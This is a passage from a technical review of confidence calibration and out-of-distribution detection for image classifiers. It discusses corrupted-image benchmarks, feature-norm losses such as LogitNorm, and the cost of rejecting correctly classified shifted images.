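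The usual test is to train a classifier on clean images and measure its ECE on corrupted copies of the test set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C provide these copies, with noise, blur, weather effects and compression at five levels of severity. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) runs this test on both with a ResNet-50 and reports the ECE at each level. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), ECE on CIFAR-100-C rose steadily with severity for every method. An ordinary fitted temperature often helped, but much less under severe corruption, especially noise.

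This matters for LogitNorm, whose calibration depends entirely on a fitted temperature. A more extreme experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how little such a temperature can help after a large change. They trained a small digit classifier on two collections of handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN's house numbers, which are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier but here are familiar classes with a new appearance. Fitting a temperature on the handwritten digits lowered ECE only from 61.9% to 61.3%. Their own method lowered it to 21.5%, but it needs unlabelled images from the new setting during training.

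*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corrupted images with images of unseen subtypes, such as an unfamiliar breed within the class "dog", matched for loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes by only 9.9, so confidence in these networks was more sensitive to visible faults in the picture than to new content. A detector based on this confidence may reject a blurry photograph of a known breed more readily than a sharp one of an unknown breed.

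### Feature norm and image quality

The best sign that the norm could track accuracy comes from Haas and colleagues, who sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by norm into 125 groups of equal size. In their network with normalised features, accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm. Each group had only 80 images, so chance alone would move its accuracy by about three percentage points, which suggests that the trend must be strong.

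With the features scaled down, softmax confidence also rose almost linearly with the norm. But all the images were clean, though some were naturally harder than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is equally likely to be right about a blurred image and a naturally difficult one with the same norm, as calibration under covariate shift requires.

Face recognition results give some evidence that poor image quality reduces the feature norm. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, features from a standard face network had larger norms on LFW, which contains mostly clear, frontal portraits, than on IJB-C, which includes low-resolution pictures and blurred video frames. The datasets also differ in people and poses, so image quality may not be the only cause. *FedLAS* (2026) also describes weaker activations and a smaller L1 norm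 for low-quality images, and uses the norm as a proxy for confidence during training.

Differences in image quality can also interfere with training on outliers. The face study used the LFW portraits as outliers for a classifier of people in IJB-C. The Objectosphere loss therefore had to shorten the feature vectors of clear portraits while keeping those of blurrier pictures long, and it didn't separate known from unknown people well. Using IJB-C pictures of other people as the outliers, which were similar in quality, worked better.

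The study also found that the classifier rejected many low-quality pictures of known people. It correctly identified 54.0% of known faces after Objectosphere training, down from 77.2% with the original features from ArcFace, a strong face network. Both figures use a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of unknown faces. The paper suggests that the added layers had adapted too closely to the good photographs used for enrolment. Short feature vectors can't have caused the rejections directly, because the system compared faces by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

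### Tests on corrupted images

No one seems to have published calibration error on corrupted images for LogitNorm, ELogitNorm or T2FNorm. The closest test used a different way of training the norm. In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary networks stay overconfident on corrupted images because the feature norm hardly changes when an image is corrupted. In their experiments, calibration got worse during the part of training when the norm grew while the angles changed slowly.

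Their method replaces the norm in each logit with (‖h‖ + β)/α, where training sets the constants α and β. The offset β supplies the length that every image needs for a low loss, which leaves ‖h‖ free to vary from image to image. After training, they lower β to a value β′ that calibrates the network on clean validation images. They then let the offset fade for short vectors:

effective norm = ‖h‖/α + (β′/α) · (1 − exp(−c‖h‖))

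With α = 1, β′ = 5 and c = 0.576, for example, norms of 6 and 1 become 10.8 and 3.2. A constant offset would have given 11 and 6, so the fading offset makes the short vector's confidence fall much further. Tian and colleagues say they choose c so that the exponential term is 0.1 at one standard deviation below the average norm, but their printed formula makes it 0.9, so it is unclear which value they used.

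On a 28-layer wide residual network and CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 72.9% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 74.6% | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | 95.9% | 74.9% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

SNGP limits how far each layer can distort distances and replaces the last layer with one that responds to distance from the training data. The figures for SNGP and ordinary training come from an earlier paper, which did not calibrate the ordinary network after training, so some of the improvement from 15.3% to 6.7% may come from tuning β′. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) tested two standard ways of recalibrating a trained network. They brought its ECE to about 0.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images but left it at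 10.7% and 11.4% on corrupted ones. If the networks are comparable, recalibration explains about half of the improvement, and a more responsive norm could explain the rest.

For detection, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm do have a direct test. OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting adds images with a changed appearance to the familiar test set, and the detector should accept them. Ding and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-200 in a reply to reviewers. They used new photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2), corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), and drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). AUROC with the softmax confidence, in the standard setting and then the full-spectrum one, was:

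| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.34% → 54.35% | 90.13% → 66.11% | 43.92% |
| LogitNorm | 82.66% → 51.92% | 93.04% → 72.42% | 44.20% |
| ELogitNorm | 83.06% → 52.29% | 93.58% → 73.62% | 44.86% |

All three networks perform almost at chance against near-OOD images. The clean familiar images alone still score about 83%, so the shifted images alone must score lower than the combined figures. With any of the three losses, catching 95% of near-OOD images would mean rejecting about 85% of the familiar ones, under OpenOOD's convention for FPR95.

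The two normalising losses widen the existing differences. ELogitNorm's lead over cross-entropy on far-OOD images grows from 3.5 points to 7.5, while its deficit on near-OOD images grows from 0.3 to 2.1. One would expect this if the shifted images had logits about as long as those of near-OOD images but longer than those of far-OOD images, though Ding and colleagues don't report the norms. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, may help more generally. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved detection in both settings.

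### Rejecting images the classifier gets right

Good calibration and good full-spectrum detection can conflict. The ordinary ImageNet-200 network classified only 43.92% of the shifted images correctly, so a calibrated confidence would have to be low on many of them. The full-spectrum test counts those low scores against the detector because the images belong to familiar classes.

Even an ideal confidence score would have this problem. Suppose it ranked every correctly classified shifted image above every unfamiliar one, but separated misclassified shifted images from unfamiliar ones no better than chance. With 44% of the shifted images classified correctly, its AUROC on them would be 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 50%, or 72%. A higher AUROC would require recognising that an image belongs to a known class even when the classifier gets that class wrong.

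Rejecting shifted images can also discard correct predictions. If a classifier labels 70 of 100 blurred photographs correctly and the detector rejects 60 of the 100, at least 30 of the rejected photographs had the correct label. This loss may be acceptable if a doctor looks at every rejected scan, but less so if a car ignores objects it can't identify.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10 classifiers that keep adapting during testing. They applied the most severe corruptions to the familiar images and used house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. One method, Tent, classified 85.26% of the familiar images correctly when it accepted everything. At the threshold with the best average of familiar accuracy and unfamiliar rejection, it accepted and correctly classified only 70.19% of the familiar images, and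 rejected 59.79% of the unfamiliar ones. UniEnt+, a stronger detector, rejected 90.08% of the unfamiliar images, but its familiar accuracy fell from 84.45% to 64.87%. The thresholds therefore discarded 15 to 20 correct answers for every 100 familiar images. None of these networks was trained with norm regularisation.

Using one score to catch misclassified familiar images and another to detect unfamiliar images might reduce the conflict. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at catching misclassified familiar images, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The best scores for unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training classes. In convolutional networks, scores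 based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as that distance grew.

Making features better for OOD detection may also make the network generalise less well to other data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse had both effects. Normalising the logits did not have this drawback in the full-spectrum test, where LogitNorm and ELogitNorm were both slightly more accurate than cross-entropy on the shifted images.
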